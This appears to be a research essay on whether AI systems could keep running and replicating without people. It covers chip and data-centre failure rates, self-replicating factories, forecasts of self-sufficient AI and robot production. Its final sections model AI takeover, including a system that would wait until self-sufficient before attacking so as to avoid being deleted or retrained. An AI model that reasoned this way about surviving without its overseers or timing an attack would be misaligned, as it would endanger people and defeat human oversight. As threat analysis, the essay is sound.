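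How long a cooling system would run before it failed is harder to estimate. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) counts cooling capacity and water among the physical limits on AI, but nobody seems to have published a figure for a large site with no staff, so the estimates here are guesses. Sites that evaporate mains water would probably fail within days of the waterworks' pumps losing power. A sealed system might last for months, until a pump failed or a filter clogged.

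Individual network links inside data centres rarely fail. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba finds that 0.057% of the links between its servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At that rate, half the links would still work after about a century. But a job that needs every link at once can fail quickly. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a training job on 100,000 GPUs would probably hit its first failure within half an hour.

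The connections between cities would probably fail when the electricity does, because long-distance cables need powered equipment to boost the signal. A solar-powered site could keep running, but it might be unable to communicate with other sites or send its weights to them. Cable cuts are a smaller worry in this scenario, since people's anchors, fishing gear and diggers cause most of them.

### Repairs and spare parts

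Software can deal with many hardware faults by itself. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures over 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Ten were GPU faults, and the standard response to each was to reset the GPU, reboot the machine or restart the program.

Other repairs, such as taking out a network card and pushing it back in, are easy for a person but impossible for an AI system without robots. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) covers two kinds of network card in one company's servers. This repair resolved 63% of cases with one kind and 39% with the other.

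Serious faults need parts or specialists. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 accelerators with software that handles most failures automatically, but repairs to broken machines mostly had to wait for an outside company to service the accelerators. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found that between 2% and 5% of its hardware failed each month, often needing repair by the vendor. At those rates, half the hardware would be out of action after between 13 months and three years if nobody repaired it.

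### How long the chips would last

New chips would stop arriving at once, but the effect would take years to show. A common figure is that 9% of AI chips fail each year, which Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. If a fraction f fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − f)^t, so half are left after

t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − f)

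With f at 0.09, that is about 7.3 years.

The 9% is a rate of interruptions in a single training run, not the share of chips that died. Lockwood reproduces Meta's counts, which show 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory in 54 days. With about 16,000 GPUs, that is 9% a year. But a chip that interrupts a job may work again after a reset, as Lablup's figures suggest, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions.

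A more recent figure from Meta is much lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job using about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions they classify. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the rate of these faults is about 3.3% per GPU per year. If each one permanently disabled a GPU, half the GPUs would be left after about 21 years.

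Used chips don't seem to fail much faster than new ones. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU released in 2018, for a year. They had eight hardware failures, or 6.25%. At that rate, half the cards would be left after about 11 years. With so few failures, the true rate could be between about 3% and 12%. The team had also tested the cards beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

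The most pessimistic of these figures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets chip losses at 0.3 a year on the assumption that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That loss rate looks too high for the machine as a whole. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among Titan's 19,319 older GPUs, so 78% of them left service without failing.

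| Rate taken from | Yearly losses | Half left after |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, as used in GATE | 26% | 2.3 years |
| Meta's Llama 3 run | 9% | 7.3 years |
| Cao and colleagues | 6.25% | 11 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 21 years |

An annual chip failure rate of 3% to 6% seems the best present estimate. It assumes a constant rate, but many of the Titan supercomputer's failures came around three and a half years into service, and engineers traced them to failing resistors on the GPU boards. If copies on different continents ran on boards with a flaw like that, they would start losing chips at about the same time.

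Temperature also affects how long GPUs last. Titan blew cold air in from the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs nearest the bottom survived for three years. He also traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous source quoted in an investor's tweet. However, newer chips may be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the H100's average time between memory errors is less than a third of the older A100's.

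A system that needs 32 accelerators, like the copy of Kimi K3 that Hyperstack ran, would lose two a year at an annual loss rate of 6.25%. Ten idle spares in the same cluster would keep it running for about five years if software could switch to them without anyone moving hardware.

On nearly any of these figures, the power would fail while the chips still had most of their working life left. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, it would take more than 2,600 days to lose half of them, while Una expects most of the North American grid to be down within a day.

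### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The research group AI Impacts builds on this dependence in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a response to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) AI Impacts points out that the AI could kill everyone and still not win, because data centres need a power grid, and people run the grid and make and replace its many breakable parts.

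Chips are the hardest part to replace. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, which is shorter than most of the figures above imply, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number. Making advanced chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step relies on a few key companies in different parts of the world, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down. New engineers learn it by working alongside experienced ones, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

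A superintelligence might be able to work out how to maintain the power, chips and networks itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying, and that a system with long-term goals would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't guarantee success, because most people have such hands and still take years to learn a skilled trade.

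The system could first test itself by making chips or running its own grid while people were still alive. AI Impacts expects people to notice such a test much more easily than they would notice a system lying about its goals. The system could instead persuade or force the experts to teach it, but it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

This is a good argument against a plan in which a system that has never run an industry kills everyone and expects to manage without them. It is weaker against a system that waits until it has tested whether it can run industry. People might ask an AI to run chip factories because it does so more cheaply, and the testing could then happen openly as part of ordinary business. A system able to kill everyone at once would presumably also have planned its electricity supply.

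One commenter similarly objects that the post contains no attempt to solve the problems from the AI's point of view and so leaves out obvious partial solutions. For example, the AI doesn't need to match today's chip industry if it can run on existing chips for a few decades while it learns. Whether it can do that depends mostly on power.

### Solar panels and scavenged chips

In his essay *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to become superintelligent quite suddenly. He and a commenter argued about whether such a system would still need human industry. The commenter thought it would, because the robots, solar cells and chips it relied on would otherwise stop working within weeks or months.

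Byrnes asks the commenter to imagine that all humans suddenly die, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can start another copy of itself, and when one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Solar cells can work for 30 years, he says, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He thinks the AI could find hundreds of millions of GPUs in data centres. He doesn't see what would break within weeks or months.

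The commenter answered that the power grid would collapse within days and the AI would lose electricity within two weeks. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for that reason. He admitted that many home systems switch off when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and common parts. The commenter then said they had missed that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

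Byrnes has the better argument here. The claim about weeks or months is roughly right, or even generous, for a system that runs on the grid, but it is wrong for solar panels and chips. However, his reply depends on another guess in the essay, that human-level AI will need only about one gaming GPU.

A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 80 watts on average over day and night. A gaming GPU that draws 350 watts would need about five panels, and about ten car batteries to get through a 14-hour night. Four servers with eight H100s each together draw around 40 kilowatts, which would take about 500 panels and over 1,000 car batteries. A solar farm has enough panels, so this may be possible, but two robots would have to do a lot of wiring before the first copy could run. The AI would need fewer batteries if it ran only in daylight.

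Cao and colleagues built a cluster entirely from used parts, including the motherboards, and ran a model with 70 billion parameters on it, which gives some support to the idea of scavenging. But they had skilled people, a market that sold matching components and a working electricity supply. Their old GPUs also used much more energy per token than new ones, which would be a serious drawback for a system running on a few solar panels.

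Byrnes thinks the AI would have time to learn to make new chips before the old ones ran out, though he expects this to take a long while. It could use electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. The machines are slow, but the AI could fill warehouses with them, and he considers them far easier to build than those the chip industry uses now. The commenter guessed elsewhere that AI systems without an automated economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

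Whether the AI's existing chips would last that long depends on how quickly they fail. Suppose it starts with 200 million GPUs and loses 6.25% a year. It would have about 8 million left after 50 years and about one after 300. Losing only 3.3% a year would leave several thousand after 300 years, though chips are unlikely to keep failing at such a steady rate for so long. If Byrnes is right that rebuilding takes decades, the existing chips are probably enough. If the commenter is right, they probably aren't, unless the AI keeps most of them switched off and in storage.

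### What could be tested

Several of these disagreements are factual and would be fairly inexpensive to test. A data-centre company could lock the doors of a small solar-powered site for six months, forbid remote help and record what failed. If the site ran without trouble, power and cooling would be much less of an obstacle than the maintenance objection suggests. A shutdown in the third week because of a clogged filter would count against Byrnes's optimism, at least for systems without robots.

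Chip companies and data-centre operators could publish how many accelerators fail permanently, by age and operating temperature, separately from faults that a reset fixes. This would narrow the range of half-lives, which is now 2 to 21 years, and show whether failures cluster as they did on Titan.

Robotics researchers could test scavenging by giving an AI system two robots and a house with a solar roof, and asking it to get a second computer running without grid power. Success would show that the first step of Byrnes's scenario is possible, but not that the system could make a chip.

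A team could test how much unwritten knowledge matters by trying to reproduce an old chip-making process from its documents alone, with no help from anyone who had worked on it. If they succeeded quickly, unwritten knowledge would matter less than AI Impacts thinks. If they failed, a superintelligence might still succeed, because it could run more experiments or reason better from the results. The guess about a single gaming GPU can't be tested until somebody builds such an AI.

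### What the objection proves

As the maintenance objection shows, software replication alone is not enough for a superintelligence to survive long without people. A thousand copies on the North American grid could all stop within a day of one another, while a single copy at a solar-powered site might run for years. The number of copies then matters much less than what each one runs on. Even the solar-powered copy eventually needs new panels and chips, which can't be made by copying files.

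Copies are still useful while people keep the infrastructure running, because two sites can be independent with respect to one event and not another. During that time, fires, bad cables and regional wars are the more likely dangers, and distant copies protect against them, as AWS's customers in the Gulf found.

Human industry also consists of many companies in many countries, so one fault can't shut it all down. When one company fails, others usually take over at least part of its work. A pandemic or a war could remove the staff from some regions and leave them at work in others, so a system would be better off with copies in both. Extra copies can't protect against an event that disables all of them, but this greatly limits their value only if such an event is likely.

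## What would AI need in order to maintain and build its own hardware?

To maintain and build its own hardware, an AI system would need machines that can make every part it depends on, including the machines' own parts. It would also need energy to run them and enough practical knowledge to keep them working. No AI system has all this today, and people who study the question disagree by decades about when one might.

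### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Many people thought this was impossible. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) report a common objection in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The machine would need a complete description of itself, but that description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

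Von Neumann's answer was to use one set of instructions in two ways. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, moving among spare parts. The machine follows the tape, picking up parts, attaching the ones it needs and putting back the rest, until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the second machine on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine copies it instead of building it from a description. Living cells do much the same when they follow their DNA to make proteins and separately copy the DNA.

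Von Neumann gave a rigorous proof only for a simpler, artificial world, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but it doesn't explain where a real machine would get its parts.

In today's tests of software replication, the weights play the role of the instruction tape in von Neumann's self-replicating machine. The AI system only has to copy them and start the copy, because people have already built the second computer. Von Neumann warned that replication becomes trivial if one assumes complicated enough parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Installing a model on a waiting server is harder, but it also depends on hardware that someone else made.

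### Closure

A machine without a supply of spare parts would have to make them from raw materials. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own needs that a system can meet. In Freitas and Gilbreath's terms, a system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its parts, energy closure if it can generate the power this takes, and information closure if it can direct every step without outside help.

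A superintelligence might supply most of the information itself. Machines' inability to do this was a serious gap in 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes fallback plans for a lunar factory in which people would control the machines remotely from Earth, or live in the factory and help it replicate. An AI as good as any engineer could take over these people's planning, and its remaining problems would mostly be physical.

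Matter is difficult because each gap tends to open others. If a factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a bearing machine, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m new kinds of part in extra machines. Those new parts require more in turn, so the full list is

N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m)

If the list starts with 10,000 kinds of part and m is 0.5, it grows to 20,000. If m is 0.9, it grows to 100,000. If m is 1 or more, the list grows without limit and the factory can't reach full closure.

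Human industry already makes all its own machines, so we know the list of required machines is finite. But that industry relies on billions of people and on mines on every inhabited continent. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, as Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge.

A NASA study in the summer of 1980 made the most detailed early attempt at an answer. The team designed a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build copies of itself. The seed would weigh about 100 tonnes, including 22 tonnes of solar canopy and 12 tonnes of robots for paving the site, and would use about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, it would make its own weight in products every year. If every factory built only copies, there would be 512 of them after ten working years. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could expect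 to launch that much, so the figure isn't an estimate of the smallest factory that would work.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a system could make 90% to 96% of what it needed. The rest would be imported "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Gilbreath show that doing without these imports would take far more raw material. To make more than 90% of what it needs, a system would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, depending on the design. To make everything, it would have to process 45 kilograms with a design that uses only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 with one that uses 84 elements in the proportions that American industry consumes.

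Even 99% closure leaves a system dependent on its supplier. Each new 100-tonne factory would still need one imported tonne. If the number of factories doubled every year, growing from one to 512 would take 511 imported tonnes, 256 of them in the last year. If the supplier could send only ten tonnes a year, the factories could build only ten copies a year in total, however many there were, and they could build none if the shipments stopped.

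Mass is also a misleading measure for an AI system, because the small share a factory can't make may include the chips. The central computer in the lunar design weighs 2.2 tonnes, so a factory could make almost 98% of its own mass and still be unable to make the computer that runs it. It could produce any amount of steel and glass without adding a copy of the AI. The equipment needed to make the chips would also weigh far more than the chips themselves. Just one of today's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, weighs more than the whole lunar seed.

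A system could start with low closure and raise it gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that becomes fully self-sustaining over about 20 years, with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon in that time. People operate the machines remotely at first, and the machines later run themselves. The industry ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots assuming faster growth. These results come from what the study calls simple modelling, and they vary widely with the assumptions. The gradual approach is still the more realistic one for AI, since people already make the vitamin parts.

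### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that amounts to full closure for AI. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that keep that industry going.

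The AI systems would first have to keep the electricity on, because most of the present grid would fail within days without people. They would use robots to repair power lines, generators and buildings, and to replace whatever couldn't be repaired. For a while they could run more copies on the same chips by becoming more efficient. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and build new data centers and power stations for the finished chips.

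To keep growing for centuries, AIs would also have to find substitutes when a material or energy source ran short, and cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. Cotra adds that they might need to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. She thinks all this would take new science, and that the hardware might become unrecognisable, perhaps microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

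Even very capable AI systems could fail the test if the power stations still depended on human workers on the day people died, because the systems might not be able to build and place enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because AI will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and adds that an AI company could buy or replace a supplier that moved too slowly.

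She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the milestone has been reached. Robots would be doing most of the work while a few people still did odd jobs, and it wouldn't be clear whether anything would stop without those people. Sending everyone home from the mines, power stations and chip factories would settle the question, but no company is likely to do that.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes adequacy, the point when machines can first do a whole sector's work unaided, from parity, the point when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. Adequate production can be very inefficient. If AI systems could make one chip a year on their own, where people and machines now make millions, they would be adequate at making chips. But whether they were self-sufficient would also depend on how fast their existing chips failed, since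 they would slowly run out if they lost a million a year and made only one.

She thinks AI systems will reach these stages in AI research before they do in hardware production. The research would produce systems that learn new skills from far less data, and the remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. Her critics think that work will take decades.

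### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots' bodies. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is a matter of physics, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions, and he thinks today's robots are nowhere near matching it. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies far more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable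 robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee is more worried about wear. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a company called Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown, but that hasn't happened. He isn't sure why, though he suspects repair costs and thin profits. Once a good humanoid prototype exists, he expects it will take another 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion affordable robots into use.

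Lee is right to look at whether robots are profitable for businesses such as delivery companies, even though the question is about a superintelligence that has to save itself. On Cotra's test, the robots have to be in place before the people die, and until then mostly ordinary businesses decide how many to buy.

Unwritten factory knowledge is another obstacle, as AI Impacts also argues. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on that knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that the systems may be good enough at learning to start badly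 and improve by trial and error. The training would cover only jobs that somebody has paid to automate. Trial and error would cover the rest, but only if the AI systems have enough time and spare parts for their mistakes.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether automating chip factories would pay. Cotra argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand, so anything that speeds up building new factories would be worth a great deal. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the factories are short of experts. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest.

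Lee's last 1% is another case of the closure problem. A lunar factory's designers would rather import vitamin parts than process a thousand times more soil, and a business would rather pay a technician than develop a robot for a task that comes up twice a year. Automation can therefore stall just short of self-sufficiency for a long time. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models learned coding, essay writing and answering history questions at about the same time, when developers trained them on a very broad range of text. If robots learn physical skills in the same way, nobody will have to automate the rare tasks one by one. This seems to be the main disagreement between Lee and Cotra, and neither can yet cite a robot that settles it.

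AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Bacteria show that something very small can make all of its own parts, without ball bearings or lithography. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he notes that we can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects and still can't build one that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks a new kind of technology might take decades even with very clever AI. This route has no production figures or trend lines, so it is the hardest part of either forecast to check.

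### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

A population of AI systems could keep some human workers and direct them, which would be easier than becoming fully self-sufficient. Cotra imagines people with cameras on their heads and earpieces, doing unskilled physical work while the AI supplies the expertise. Lee accepts that this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if the workers were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

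Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers it would take. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that perhaps only thousands of them would have to be human. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he isn't sure whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He gives such large numbers because he thinks the leftover tasks are scattered, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. A worker in Taiwan can't do the one job that the robots can't do at a particular mine in Chile.

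Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. To cut that number from ten million to a thousand, robots would have to take over 99.99% of the work. The number of sites that need staff also sets a minimum. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If 20,000 mines, power stations and factories each needed one person present at all times, that would require about 84,000 people. To manage with a few thousand, the AI systems would need far fewer sites, or sites where work that needs a person can wait for days.

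Nobody seems to have counted the sites in the hardware supply chain. Cotra wants a map of the whole chain, from mines to data centres, that shows what people and robots each do now and how this changes each year. Making it would be tedious but not very difficult, and would probably do more to narrow this dispute than further argument.

### How many robots, and how long they last

Robot numbers can grow quickly from a small start. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made

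10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

robots in total. That is about 82 million after thirteen years and 164 million after fourteen, so the total passes 100 million during the fourteenth year.

The number of robots still working depends on how long each one lasts. The table shows how many would be working at the end of the fourteenth year, and how many new robots a year it would then take to keep 100 million at work.

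| Each robot works for | Still working after 14 years | Yearly output to keep 100 million working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 164 million | 10 million |
| 3 years | 143 million | 33 million |
| 1 year | 82 million | 100 million |
| 1 month | 7 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 week | 1.6 million | 5.2 billion |

While output doubles every year, a one-year robot lifespan matters surprisingly little, because half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. Once growth stops, factories would have to replace all 100 million robots every year, which is ten times the work required if robots lasted ten years. If robots lasted only a week, replacing them all every week would be unworkable.

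A robot population without people must also meet a stricter condition, which is that each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it. Suppose that mining the materials for a robot, making it and repairing it take 500 hours of robot labour. A robot that runs day and night but lasts only a week does 168 hours of work, so the population shrinks no matter how many factories it has. One that runs 20 hours a day and lasts a year does 7,300 hours, enough to make 14 more. This applies the birth-death model's requirement, that copies appear faster than they disappear, to machines. A robot that breaks every week could still meet it if another robot could fix it in an hour, which is why Lee asks how much work repairs take as well as about breakdowns.

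Actual production has already passed the first year of the example. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026), or around 18,000 according to another firm, IDC (CGTN, 2026). They shipped about 19,100 more in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which also gives a projection of 60,000 for the full year. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 for the same six months (The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, 2026). The firms probably define "humanoid" differently. Many of the robots are small, and only about 1,300 of the 5,200 that the market leader, AgiBot, shipped in 2025 were full-size.

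It is less clear how much useful work humanoid robots do. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, but neither suggests that many of the robots do maintenance work such as repairing power stations.

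If 60,000 robots ship in 2026 and shipments double every year, the cumulative total passes 100 million in 2036. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts slower growth, with just over 510,000 shipments a year by 2030, or about 70% growth a year from 60,000. At that rate, the total passes 100 million in 2039. If ten million robots were enough, annual doubling would produce them by 2033.

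These dates are much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's, so the number of robots alone doesn't justify his median of fifty years. For that, the robots would have to be too clumsy or too fragile, or growth would have to stall, which it might well do. In the doubling case, factories would make about 61 million robots in 2036, comparable to the output of the world's car industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines physical constraints on production, such as how long factories take to build and how quickly suppliers can provide components. Manufacturing output also rarely keeps doubling for long once a product is common.

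Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots and how many steps in making AI hardware still need people. Lee would watch the price of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He regards humanoids as the best early sign, because if robotics advances quickly but almost nobody buys them, people are probably still doing the last 1% of the work.

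### Starting from human industry

Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is easier than it looks, because a superintelligence could start from human industry. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that the AI could gradually reduce its dependence on people by having existing robots build more efficient robot factories, or by using existing DNA laboratories to make its own biological tools.

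An AI could begin to build its own hardware before it reached full closure, the ability to make all of its own parts. Human industry would supply the "vitamin parts", those the AI could not yet make, until it could make them itself. A lunar industry that relied on equipment and operators from Earth until it could run itself would follow the same plan. A superintelligence that people trusted might not need to hide what it was doing, since companies would pay it to design better robot factories.

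Their comparison with the early humans who started with nothing on the savannah is weaker, because those people already had full closure. They could feed themselves, heal and have children using only what grew around them, and they could fail at metalworking for thousands of years without dying out. An AI system that depends on chips from Taiwan has no such fallback. If the supply stops before it can make its own, it can run only as long as its existing chips last.

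What AI would need depends on whether people keep supplying it throughout the transition to maintaining and building its own hardware, which might take two years or forty. Steven Byrnes's scenario of a lone AI with a solar panel and two robots is the extreme case, in which supplies stop on the first day and the AI has to rely on what people left behind.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

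In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses data on American industry to estimate that an economy fully automated by AI and robots could double its output roughly every year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, explains how to get such a figure. It assumes that free robots or AI systems replace every worker. Labour then no longer limits growth, which depends instead on how long the economy's machines, buildings and power stations take to produce another set of themselves. With present methods, this takes about a year. A later part of the series allows for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, methods that use more labour, and the cheapest way of making each product from any period since 1947. This raises the maximum continuous growth rate, g, to between 1 and 2 per year. Output then doubles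 in (ln 2)/g years, or about four to eight months.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure for robots. It reports that the world's robot population took six years to double most recently, and tentatively estimates that robots that build robots might double in about a year with current physical technology. Forethought expects growth to begin with people working under AI direction, then move to robot factories and perhaps eventually to nanotechnology, with physical labour doubling in days or weeks.

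These estimates of how fast a closed system could grow assume the closure that Cotra and Lee argue about. A single missing part could limit the whole system's growth, as with the lunar factories that can import only ten tonnes a year. The first doubling would also probably be slower than later ones, because today's economy mostly makes things for people to consume and would have to switch to making machines.

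To survive, though, an AI population doesn't need to double every year. It only has to replace chips as fast as they fail, at a loss of 3% to 6% a year. A closed industry that took twenty years to double would still outpace a loss of 3% a year. If the estimates are even roughly right, speed is unlikely to be the obstacle once AI systems can make everything they need.

### A digital civilisation that makes its own hardware

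In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, lists 21 technologies that an AI civilisation would need to last without people. They include self-repair, making spare parts, finding raw materials, sensing, learning and communication. He also includes rules of ethics for AI societies, on the grounds that their members would have to share resources and cooperate.

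Yamakawa then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be for AI to achieve with full human support, with remote support and with none, on a scale from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). In four of five rounds, the models rated every technology harder to achieve with less support, and self-replication was among the hardest. Yamakawa concludes that AI would probably need more than a century to become fully independent without human help, and that help could shorten this a great deal.

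The estimate of a century is weak evidence, because language models produce such numbers from what people have written, and Yamakawa himself advises against trusting them much. In the fifth round, Google's Gemini reversed the whole order and rated most of the technologies easiest for AI alone in space. The exercise is more useful as a checklist, because it shows how many different abilities have to work at once.

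In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa expects superintelligence within a decade and self-sustaining "digital life forms" some decades or centuries later. But he questions whether self-replication is a good way for a civilisation to last. Life on Earth, he argues, preserves its information by making endless near-copies of whole individuals. The copies multiply until they compete for resources, and with powerful enough weapons the competition could destroy everything. Parents can also only have children much like themselves, which limits how quickly the design can improve.

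A digital society could instead keep its designs in shared storage and build whatever it needed. To repair a leaking dam, it would build a diving robot from a stored design, and it could take the robot apart afterwards. The robot would never reproduce. The society as a whole would have constructors, copiers and instructions, as von Neumann's machine does, but in different places, much as the queen lays the eggs for an ant colony.

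This arrangement would avoid much of the waste that Yamakawa describes, but it would need protection against members that began copying themselves without permission, since selection would favour them. It would also need multiple copies of the stored designs and multiple factories able to build from them, to avoid a single point of failure. No individual member would have to be able to self-replicate, but the society as a whole would still need full closure, including the ability to make its own chips.

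## Is an AI system that depends on people less dangerous to them?

An AI system that depends on people has a reason not to kill them all, if it wants to survive and knows that it needs them. This gives people only limited protection, because the system could still take control of them, or kill a great many, as long as enough were left to keep it running.

The reassuring argument is that an AI system that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Without people, most data centres would shut down within days, and the rest would slowly run out of chips. On this argument, a system clever enough to kill everyone would surely foresee this.

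The argument assumes that the system values its own survival, understands how much it depends on people, and can't end that dependence, but any of these assumptions could be false.

### Systems that die with their victims

Omohundro and Bostrom give good reasons to expect a system with long-term goals to value survival, but a system can achieve some goals before it loses power. If a terrorist group tells a system to start a pandemic, the system needs electricity only until the pathogen is released, so its dependence on the people who maintain it gives it no reason to spare them.

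Even if a system values survival, needing people restrains it only if it believes that it needs them, and it can misjudge this. For example, it might read every manual on chip-making and conclude that it could run the factories without the engineers. If AI Impacts is right that much of the engineers' knowledge isn't written down, the system might kill everyone and then break down itself.

The restraint also has to work on every dangerous system. Suppose 1,000 separately built systems could each do enough damage, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making this mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes it within a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

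### Waiting until people aren't needed

A system that understands its dependence can wait until it no longer needs people. Let A be its chance of achieving its long-term goal if it attacks today, and A′ its chance if it attacks once it is self-sufficient. Let h be the yearly chance that people discover its plans and delete or retrain it. Waiting t years is better for the system if

(1 − h)^t × A′ > A

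With A at 5%, A′ at 60% and h at 10%, the system does better by waiting if self-sufficiency is at most 23 years away. Waiting is therefore better if self-sufficient AI arrives within ten years, as Cotra expects, but not if it takes fifty, Lee's median forecast. If h is 50%, the limit falls to three years.
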